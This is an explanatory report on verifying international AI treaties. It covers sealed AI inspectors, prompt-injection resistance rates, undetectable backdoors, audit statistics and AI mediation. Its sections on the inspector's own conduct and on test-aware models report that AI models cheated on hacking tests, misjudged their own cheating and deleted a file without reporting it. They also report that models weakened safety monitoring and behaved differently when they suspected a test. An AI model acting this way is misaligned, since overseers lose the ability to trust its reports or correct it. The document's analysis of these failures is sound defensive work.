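The speed of the violation can matter as much as the accuracy of each check. Suppose a monitor checks weekly, with an independent 20% chance of noticing an illegal run each time, and the other side needs 30 days to respond. If the run takes 100 days, ten checks happen early enough to leave time for a response, and the chance of timely detection is 89%. If better algorithms or more chips cut the run to 40 days, only one check happens early enough, and the chance falls to 20%.

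## AI inspectors and resistance to manipulation

An AI inspector would examine a government's secret records inside a sealed computer, report only whether the government had kept an agreement, and then lose all memory of what it had read. Forethought imagines AI arms inspectors that governments could trust not to leak sensitive information. Such inspectors would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, because a state could allow much more access without its rival learning much more. But the inspected government supplies the records, so it can look for mistakes the AI makes and exploit them.

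### How a sealed inspection would work

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose that a capable AI model could take the place of a go-between whom both parties trust. In one of their examples, a regulator checks whether a company stores passwords safely, without seeing the company's code. For a treaty that limits AI training, the steps might be:

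1. The two governments agree on a model, the exact question it must answer, the records it will read and the only answers it may give, such as "yes" and "no".
2. Their engineers examine the machine together. They might X-ray its chips, compare the images with the blueprints, and put the machine in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.
3. The machine proves what software it is running. The rival government sends it a fresh random number. The hardware combines this number with a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the software, and signs the result with a secret key locked inside the chip. Different software would produce a different fingerprint, and the random number stops anyone from replaying an old proof.
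4. The inspected government sends in its encrypted records, and the model reads them.
5. A separate program blocks every output except the agreed answers, and both governments receive the verdict.
6. The operators cut the power, which erases the machine's working memory.

A yes-or-no verdict can carry at most one bit of information, so a thousand verdicts can carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as a 125-character text message. One bit can still be sensitive if the question is about a secret weapon, so the inspected government has to approve the questions too.

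Human inspectors can't offer this. The American inspectors at the Russian missile factory, thirty by Uppsala University's count, could work from the gate because missiles are large. Someone checking how a company trained an AI model may have to read its code and logs, which the company wants to keep secret. Lawfare therefore considers computing on hidden data a great improvement over sending people to look at sensitive equipment.

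*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on six layers of checks, compares three kinds of auditor. Software that runs fixed tests cannot follow up on unexpected findings, so its designers have to foresee every kind of evidence. Human auditors can follow up, but they remember what they see, so one proposal is to physically isolate the volunteers who do this work. AI auditors could follow up as people do, and their operators could wipe their memory afterwards.

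### A working prototype

Duddu and He (2026) built a small version of such a system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. It runs a language model on hardware that keeps other software out and can prove what it is running. After a one-time check of about a minute, the proofs added less than 0.2% to the running time in two test applications. Cryptography could hide the data without relying on a trusted chip, but in earlier tests a small model took about five minutes to produce each token with this method. At that rate, a 500-token report would take almost two days.

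The prototype answers in ordinary text, which can reveal more secret information than a yes or no. When Duddu and He sent queries designed to extract secrets, the undefended models revealed them in 49% to 100% of cases. Extra training and a second model that screened the answers cut this to 4% or less, but these defences made one of the three models noticeably worse at comparing private lists. Either government may therefore try to manipulate the inspector, the inspected one to get a false verdict and its rival to get the secrets.

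The prototype relies on everyone trusting the chip's maker, and it does not defend against attacks that infer secrets from the chip's timing or power use. Rival governments may not accept either limitation. *If you can't trust then verify* points out that decades of arms talks never produced a chip design that both the United States and Russia could trust. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the versions of this hardware that existed in 2025. Harack proposes a data center that both sides verify and thinks serious investment could make checks on AI development in data centers possible within a few years.

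### Why ordinary accuracy says little

Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure how well an AI inspector handles a cheater who searches for its blind spots. A cheater with a private copy of the inspector can find one by testing disguises on it. Suppose the inspector fails to detect 0.3% of the disguises a government might use to hide a violation. A government that gets one try has a 0.3% chance of escaping detection. If it has a copy of the inspector, it can test 1,000 disguises, with a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and submit only that one. As long as the real inspector responds like the copy, the miss rate for this violation is then close to 100%.

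Auditability makes this worse, because rivals want to examine the inspector before they rely on it, and a thorough examination may give them a copy to practice deceiving. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that open models seem the natural choice but let adversaries prepare misleading inputs offline. Yet with today's secured hardware, fully proving what is running practically requires an open model. Baker and colleagues suggest letting outsiders vet some details of a verification system while keeping others confidential. A cheater who can't practice offline has to experiment on the real inspector, where a failed attempt may be evidence of cheating.

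AI inspectors also need ordinary accuracy, which AI models can lack even on simple tasks. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini-1.5-Flash, now an old model, to check solutions to a puzzle in which linked points on a network must have different colours. It approved only 14% of the valid solutions. A treaty inspector with the same error rate would raise false alarms in 86% of cases where a party was complying. The model did better at writing a program to check the solutions. An AI inspector could likewise leave exact checks to ordinary software and use its own judgment only where no exact test exists.

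### Forgery, deception, tampering and disputes

A false or contested verdict can have four quite different causes, and a model that is harder to mislead solves only one of them.

| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Forged evidence | A government submits a false log of its computer use | Comparison with evidence the government does not control |
| Inputs crafted to mislead the model | A government words its records so that the model misjudges them | A more robust model, and ordinary software for exact checks |
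| Tampering with the system | Someone alters the chip, the model or the link that carries the verdict | Joint inspection, seals and proof of what software is running |
| Disputes over what counts as compliance | The parties disagree about whether improving an old model counts as training a new one | Clearer rules, and people with authority to settle the dispute |

Forged evidence can defeat even a perfect model, because the model can judge a false log correctly and still be wrong about what the government did. Proving that the agreed software read the submitted records does not show that the records are genuine. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explores how to prove mathematically that confidential data supports a claim without revealing anything else. For example, an employer could learn that a worker is fit to work at heights without seeing any medical records. Such a proof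 has a similar limit, because it establishes only that suitable data exists, and someone still has to confirm that the data belongs to that worker.

Disputes over compliance arise because people write the inspector's question in ordinary language. In the regulator example, the model must decide whether the way a company stores data "would endanger the customer" if someone broke in. Reasonable people can disagree about what that covers. Shumailov and colleagues think such imprecision rules out a full proof that the system answers correctly. A government that loses on an ambiguous point may reject the verdict even if nobody manipulated anything.

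Baker and colleagues argue that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it at the system's weakest point, because a rational cheater will cheat there. If an AI inspector resists 99% of misleading inputs but a forged log succeeds 40% of the time, a cheating government will forge the log, and about 40% of violations will go undetected.

### Measured resistance to manipulation

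An AI inspector has to follow the instructions both governments agreed on and ignore any that one of them hides in the records. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in October 2026. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct attempts to override its instructions, but 97.13% when the attempt was inside material it was reading. The lower score matters more for an inspector, because its main job is to read what a suspect hands over.

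Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, pays members of the public to try to make models break their rules. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of a November 2026 contest that ranked 24 models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The table uses these rates and OpenAI's to show the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming that attempts are independent and that OpenAI's scores are rates per attempt.

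| Failure rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (GPT-6 Sol, direct) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3% (best in the contest) | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, hidden in material) | 2.9% | 25% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 11.4% (worst in the contest) | 11% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In the earlier example, a state that suspected a 10% chance of cheating could accept a miss rate of about 9%. If the model's failure rate is 2.87%, the miss rate stays within that limit when the cheater has three private rehearsals but exceeds it with four. If the failure rate is 0.01%, the cheater would need about 950 rehearsals to reach the limit. Whether such a model is good enough therefore depends mostly on how often the cheater can practise.

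Attempts are not really independent. In the contest, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants made any model break its rules, but those who did managed it an average of 133 times each. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, but the average failure rate still probably understates what a skilled team can do once it has found a method that works. The contest did not test whether participants could get models to give false verdicts on treaty compliance, for which the rates could be higher or lower.

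Better training has not reliably solved the problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left AI agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. A model that blocked 9,900 copies of one attack but fell for 100 different ones would score 99%, so a government that saw only the score could badly overestimate the model's resistance to manipulation.

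Safeguards built into a system's design look more promising. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes one for groups of AI agents that pass work to each other. No attack succeeded on one benchmark. On another, the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than they did with separate safeguards on each agent. That is a small loss if the safeguard also withstands attacks by a determined government. The safeguard stops outsiders from hijacking an agent, but it would not expose a forged log.

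### The inspector's own conduct

An AI inspector can also fail without interference from the inspected government. For example, it might skip most of the records and report that everything was in order. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on how often models cheated in its hacking tests by going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. All five models cheated. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 tests. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

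The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that when AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. An AI inspector's account of its own thoroughness would therefore be weak evidence. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also warns that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. More capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect.

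The governments could write a ban on shortcuts into the agreed instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested instructions of this kind with 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under an anti-cheating instruction than without one.

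Cheating rates varied widely between models in Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker. The tracker's cheating test covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

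Even at a cheating rate of 0.8%, an inspector that did 100 independent inspections would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. Not every shortcut would change a verdict, and the tests involved ordinary computer tasks, not inspections. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the tracker, lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers. Rivals may therefore have to choose between a model they can examine fully and one that cheats less.

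An AI treaty inspector would also need monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission. Rivals would find it even harder to rule out misconduct that a model hides, or avoids only when it suspects it is being tested.

### Inspectors that explore

Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to serve as auditors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that within one to four years (2026 to 2029), AI could do useful work on secret data and release only a harmless result. It cautioned that a model capable of the work might not be trustworthy and that models needed to resist manipulation better. Models have since become much more capable, as their results on long hacking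 tasks show. The 2026 measurements give more support to the doubts about reliability and robustness.

One reply is that these measurements mostly concern models that work with what someone gives them, and that an inspector that could gather its own evidence would be harder to fool. It could request missing files, operate cameras or robots on the site, and compare the computer logs with electricity bills and chip deliveries. A cheater would then have to make all of this evidence agree instead of forging a single log. If five independent comparisons each had a 40% chance of exposing a forgery, together they would expose it about 92% of the time.

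Evading one check can also increase exposure to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. It may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such construction, whose staff could reveal the project.

The 92% figure holds only if the comparisons are independent. If the inspected government controls the cameras, the electricity bills and the delivery records, it can alter them all to match. Each new source is also another place to hide misleading material. At GPT-6 Sol's measured rate, an inspector that opened 100 files, each containing one independent attempt to mislead it, would have a 95% chance of falling for at least one. A camera also cannot settle whether an activity breaks an ambiguous rule.

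Letting an AI inspector explore also weakens the isolation that makes it attractive. In the design by Shumailov and colleagues, the model sees only what the parties submit, and only the verdict comes out. An inspector that requests files or sends a robot into a building reveals what it is investigating, and every extra connection could leak information. Exploration therefore makes an inspector harder to deceive with forged records but also harder to isolate.

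AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* gives AI a more modest role. Inspectors would use it to search a company's logs and messages for possible violations, then review what it flagged themselves, question staff and examine the hardware. The inspectors could catch many of the AI's false alarms but few of the violations it missed, and they would remember the company's secrets.

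## How rivals could audit an AI verifier

An AI verifier could catch 999 of every 1,000 violations and still be useless to two rival governments if neither had evidence that it did. A government can't observe the true miss rate, so it has to base its decision on the rates its evidence can't rule out. In an earlier example, a state that suspected a 10% chance of cheating, and stood to lose 99 times what it could gain, could accept a miss rate of up to 9.1%. If that state has watched the verifier catch ten violations out of ten, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, so a cautious state would refuse to rely on it.

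Attackers rarely need such evidence, because they can simply try a tool on a target.

### What clean trials prove

Suppose two governments test a verifier on *n* independent violations. If its miss rate is *p*, the chance that it catches all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that would have given a clean test only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

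For small *p* the solution is very close to

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that a miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. The table gives the number of clean trials that would satisfy different states under the earlier formula for relying on a verifier.

| Chance that the partner cheats | Loss relative to gain | Highest acceptable miss rate | Clean trials needed |
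|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 times | 9.1% | 32 |
| 50% | 99 times | 1.0% | About 300 |
| 50% | 999 times | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 90% | 999 times | 0.011% | About 27,000 |

A verifier that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail such a test. Even a verifier with a miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a miss. For a 90% chance, its miss rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. The governments could instead allow some misses in a longer test. Ten misses in 20,000 trials would put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 0.085%, below the 0.1% limit, but this would take nearly seven times as many trials.

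Each of these trials has to contain a violation, because they measure how often the verifier misses one. Measuring the false alarm rate takes a separate set of compliant cases. Testers may be able to afford thousands of staged violations if each is a doctored computer log, but not if each is a secret data center. The trials also have to be independent. If the testers make 3,000 cases by changing small details in 30 basic ones, and the verifier treats all versions of a case alike, they have effectively run 30 trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 10%.

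### When the cheater chooses the case

The 3/*n* rule holds only if real cases resemble the test cases. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a random sample of past applications, but this will not reveal how the model treats very rare kinds of application.

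Suppose a treaty verifier has one blind spot, covering 1 in 5,000 of the possible test cases. A run of 3,000 random trials has a 55% chance of never testing it. The governments would then correctly conclude that the average miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, but a cheater who found the blind spot could use it every time.

Testers can look for blind spots on purpose instead of sampling at random, but that gives up the statistical guarantee. If a skilled team tries 3,000 tricks and all of them fail, the result puts no upper bound on how often a team with better ideas would succeed. Joint testing also creates a conflict of interest, because a government that discovers a blind spot can keep quiet and exploit it later. Each government therefore learns little when the other's testers report finding nothing, and it needs testers of its own who are at least as good.

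### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The company that trains the bank's model could also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer. It could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as a few different digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval. A government that trained a treaty verifier could use a backdoor to make the model judge any of that government's violations compliant.

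Goldwasser and colleagues used two methods to prove that some backdoors are undetectable. One works on any model and uses digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. The trainer makes the model check each input for a hidden valid signature. Anyone with the key can add one to an input and get the answer they want. An inspector who lacks the key and can only put questions to the model has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from a model without the backdoor. This method may not fool an inspector who can also read the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training.

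The other method would fool that inspector too. The trainer uses the agreed data and the agreed procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Even someone who has the weights, the data and those random numbers cannot tell the resulting model from one trained honestly.

Both proofs assume, as much of modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and that the inspector has limited computing power. The stronger proof covers only simple models, including networks with a single hidden layer, and not the large language models that a treaty would probably use. It shows that an inspector can't count on finding every backdoor, but not that every backdoor in a large model would go undetected.

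*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a reply from October 2026, narrows the danger further for attackers who can only corrupt the labels on training examples. Such an attacker has to teach the model which inputs should trigger the backdoor. If the model can learn that rule from examples, an inspector with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the inspector's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

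This would help a government that worries about corrupted data from outsiders. It would help much less if the rival trained the model, because Kaneko's result doesn't apply to someone who writes the backdoor into the weights or controls the random numbers. The inspector also needs examples that trigger the backdoor, which access to the weights doesn't provide. Such examples often come from studying an incident afterwards, and under a treaty that incident might be the violation itself.

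The safest remedy is to control how the model is made. The two governments could agree on the data and the training program and then choose the random numbers together. Each side would pick a number, publish a fingerprint of it, and reveal the number only after both fingerprints were public. If the program combines the two numbers properly, the result is random as long as at least one side chose honestly. The trainer would also have to prove that it ran the agreed program. Goldwasser and colleagues say this proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and that the approach is much harder to apply when the trainer contributes expertise as well as machines, as a leading AI company would.

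Retraining the finished model a little does not reliably remove the signature-based backdoor, which can survive it. Whistleblowers may expose a backdoor that software misses, since an engineer who helped plant it would know about it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the ways to check developers' claims.

### Models that suspect a test

An AI verifier may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

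A verifier can recognise a test and still behave as it normally does. If it overlooks a forged log by honest mistake, it will overlook it in a test too. The concern is that a verifier might work harder or be more honest when it suspects a test. For example, it might read every record during a suspected test but skip most of them otherwise.

If a verifier behaves differently when it suspects a test, clean trials are much weaker evidence. Suppose it passes 3,000 trials but suspects a test in 95% of them. Only 150 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is 2% instead of 0.1%. Getting 3,000 trials in which it suspects nothing would take 60,000 trials. The testers would also have to identify those trials, and a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

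An AI treaty inspector would be easier to test with staged cases than a general-purpose assistant, because its work is narrow and repetitive and its operators can erase its memory after every case. The governments could mix staged cases in with real ones, recording in advance which were staged and keeping that list sealed until the model had given its verdicts. If the model could not tell them apart, its suspicion that it was being tested would do no harm, because it would be equally suspicious during real inspections. But AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data can give a test away. Convincing staged cases need realistic records, and the governments most able to supply them are trying to keep such records secret.

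AI models are becoming harder to oversee. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might degrade, including the auditing of models before release. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that evaluations might catch up if an international agreement slowed frontier AI, but that would be too late for an agreement that could not begin without those evaluations.

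### What the auditors would have to see

Tests alone can miss blind spots, backdoors and pretence, so each government would want its own specialists to inspect the system's internals. Every part they examine could reveal a defect, but it also contains something its owner would rather hide.

| What auditors examine | What they might find | What its owner gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples that teach the model to excuse certain violations | Sources and methods, including any intelligence on how states cheat |
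| Weights | Some kinds of backdoor | The whole model, which a rival could copy and practise against |
| Code | Errors and altered instructions | Engineering methods, and flaws that hackers could use |
| Hardware | Modified chips and hidden connections | Chip designs and the security of the building |
| Test cases and results | Gaps in the testing | A list of what the verifier is likely to miss |

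If the two governments built a verifier for the treaty from public data, it would put fewer secrets at risk than a company's best commercial model, though it would probably be less capable. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends agreeing on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check while the owner withholds the weights, the training data and the test sets. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues for cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data.

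An auditor can already use cryptography to check that the model that passed the tests is the one now doing the inspections. Without this check, 3,000 clean trials are worthless, because the operator could switch models afterwards. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. The operator publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights, and then attaches a proof to each reply. The paper suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

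*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. That would be too expensive for a chatbot business, but a treaty body that inspected a few hundred sites a year could probably afford it.

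FlashProve's developers proved mathematically that the protocol is sound, but they do not promise that the paper, the proved protocol and the running code all match, so rivals would have to check that by hand. Even a backdoored model would produce valid proofs.

### METR's redacted assessment

METR's audit of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how secrecy can limit what outsiders learn even when a company cooperates. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's list of what Anthropic shared, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics, the computing devoted to each area, scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had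 between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The agreement let METR disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

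METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who can't see it has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR did judge independently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

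Anthropic made the redactions to withhold information that might help its competitors. This concern would be stronger in a treaty, where the main reader of the audit is a competitor. China would be unlikely to accept an American auditor's word about an American model, and vice versa. Each side would therefore want its own people to see the evidence, and they would remember what they saw.

Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left out almost nothing important to its conclusions. That report was about the risk that AI agents inside the companies would misbehave. Details of how quickly a company's research is advancing, and why, are far more useful to a rival, so the redactions probably grew with the commercial value of the subject.

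Direct audits between competitors remain rare. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's models. They did not reach an agreement, even though the plan covered only models that were already public.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union once faced a similar problem with a much simpler instrument. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Soviets favoured distant seismometers, while the Americans wanted to bury a cable beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

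In 1988 the two governments tried both methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Specialists from both countries measured an American explosion in Nevada in August and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. Negotiators then wrote both methods into a new protocol, which the two presidents signed in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Formal talks had begun in November 1987, nine months before the first joint measurement and about three years before the treaty took effect.

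Judged only by its number of clean trials, the experiment proved almost nothing, because two successes in two tries are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. The governments could still rely on the instruments because scientists on both sides understood the physics of shock waves, had long experience measuring their own explosions, and could compare two methods that worked on different principles. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a large AI model produces a verdict. Until someone does, rivals will have to run thousands of trials or limit the AI to work they can check in some other way.

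### Jointly trusted research

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to discuss what a similar effort for AI would involve. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, starts by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It then discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. METR's visit to Anthropic, FlashProve's proofs and meters on a data center's power supply seem to be examples of these approaches, respectively.

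The paper also sets out considerations for research on verification that both countries can trust. If engineers from both sides build an instrument together, neither side has to accept a finished product from its rival. Each learns the instrument's weaknesses firsthand, but also how to exploit them. Shih and colleagues present their work as a basis for dialogue and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Practical arrangements, they write, will need more research and testing, and the involvement of governments and industry.

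Panda and McKeon similarly advise preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and propose an exchange of verification experts. Official contacts are at an earlier stage. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to continue talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would not require either country to give the other access to its laboratories.

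According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the two countries will probably need at least one to two years to build even a loose set of arrangements, such as technical channels between expert bodies. The paper notes that many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Beijing would therefore have to decide who would conduct its audits before any could begin.

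AI also changes faster than the instruments of 1988 did. A buried cable worked the same way when the treaty entered into force as it had in Nevada. AI companies replace their best models every few months, and 3,000 clean trials of one model don't guarantee that its successor will perform as well. The governments could freeze the model they had tested, but a cheater could then use newer AI to search for the frozen model's blind spots.

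## AI brokers in negotiation, mediation and arbitration

Two governments that could not agree on an AI verifier might still use an AI broker, because they can read its proposed agreements and reject bad ones. A broker that only drafts proposals needs no audit and can be useful even if most of its proposals are bad. A broker that also keeps the parties' secrets, settles disputes or acts without approval has to be much more reliable.

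### Four roles and what their errors cost

The break-even formula for an attacker who faces a penalty, *p* > (*c* + *F*) / (*B* + *F*), also applies to a party deciding whether to use a broker. Here *c* is the cost of using the broker, *B* the value of a good result and *F* the damage from an error.

The table applies this to four roles, using illustrative amounts of damage. It includes the cost of using the broker only for suggestions, which is mainly the cost of reading them.

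| Role | Example of an error | Assumed cost, relative to the gain from a good result | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting terms that people then judge | Negotiators waste a day on a bad draft | 1% of the gain, for reading each draft | 1% |
| Passing confidential information between parties | One side learns the worst offer the other would accept | Equal to the gain | 50% |
| Issuing a binding ruling | A state has to give up something it had a right to keep | 9 times the gain | 90% |
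| Committing a party automatically | The system shuts down a data center before anyone can object | 99 times the gain | 99% |

Leaks usually do the least harm, because they spoil one negotiation, while a wrong ruling decides the whole dispute. Automatic commitments usually do the most, because the damage is done before anyone can appeal. This order can change in particular cases. For example, a leak about where a country's submarines are would do far more harm than a wrong ruling on a fishing quota. Appeals lower the threshold for rulings. If they reversed four out of five wrong rulings, the expected damage from a wrong ruling would fall from 9 times the gain from a correct one to 1.8 times, and the required success rate would fall from 90% to 64%.

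### Why rivals miss deals that would suit both

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war brings losses to both sides. Suppose two equally strong states dispute territory worth 100, and each would suffer losses worth 20 in a war. Each expects a net gain of 30 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 30.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might fail to agree on a settlement. They have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. They may also be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. A state that is growing stronger may offer its neighbour a fair split today, but the neighbour knows that nothing will stop the rising state from demanding more in ten years.

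When private information stands in the way of a deal, a broker can help if it gets the parties to reveal that information safely. Better proposals do little for a commitment problem, because the parties already know which deal they want but each doubts that the other will keep it. They need a verifier, a penalty for cheating or a system that carries out the deal automatically.

### Whose word a rival believes

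*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2002) uses a mathematical model to show why even a neutral mediator can fail to convince each side of how determined the other is. A mediator who cares only about preventing war has reason to tell each side that its opponent will fight, whether or not that is true, because the warning makes both lower their demands. A government that thought there was a 40% chance its rival would fight should still think so after the warning, since it would have heard the same thing either way. A mediator who shares the government's interests is more believable, because such a mediator would want the government to demand more if it could do so safely.

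Kydd illustrates this with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's leaders that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. They did not believe him, and Haig admitted to sympathising with the British. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to accept a deal over Kosovo, and Kydd credits Russia's known sympathy for Serbia. By then NATO had been bombing Serbia for weeks, so the two cases differed in more than the mediator's loyalties.

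An AI broker trained to produce agreements would have the same credibility problem as Kydd's neutral mediator. A high score on negotiation tests would not solve it, because a broker that frightens both sides into a deal would also score well. The parties would need to know what the broker was trying to achieve, so auditability is as important for a broker that passes on information as for a verifier.

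Kydd adds that a mediator who believes whatever the parties say gives both a reason to bluff. The mediator needs either independent sources of information or a procedure that removes that reason.

### How a broker can use secrets

In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) designed a mediation procedure in which the mediator has no information of its own and cannot enforce anything. It helps by controlling what each side learns about the other.

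Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested a version with simple numbers. Two players dispute something worth 100, and fighting destroys 30 of it. Each is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only its own strength. If a strong player fights a weak one, the strong player takes the remaining 70. Equally matched players who fight get 35 each. Both tell the broker privately whether they are strong, and the broker follows a published rule:

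- If both report that they are weak, it recommends an equal split.
- If only one reports that it is strong, it recommends 70 for that player and 30 for the other five times in eight, and an equal split three times in eight.
- If both report that they are strong, it recommends an equal split half the time. Otherwise it walks out and they fight.

If everyone is honest and accepts the recommendations, the players avoid a fight 87.5% of the time. The walkouts remove a weak player's incentive to lie. A weak player who tells the truth gets 43.75 on average. One who pretends to be strong sometimes gets 70 but sometimes fights a strong opponent and gets nothing, which also averages 43.75.

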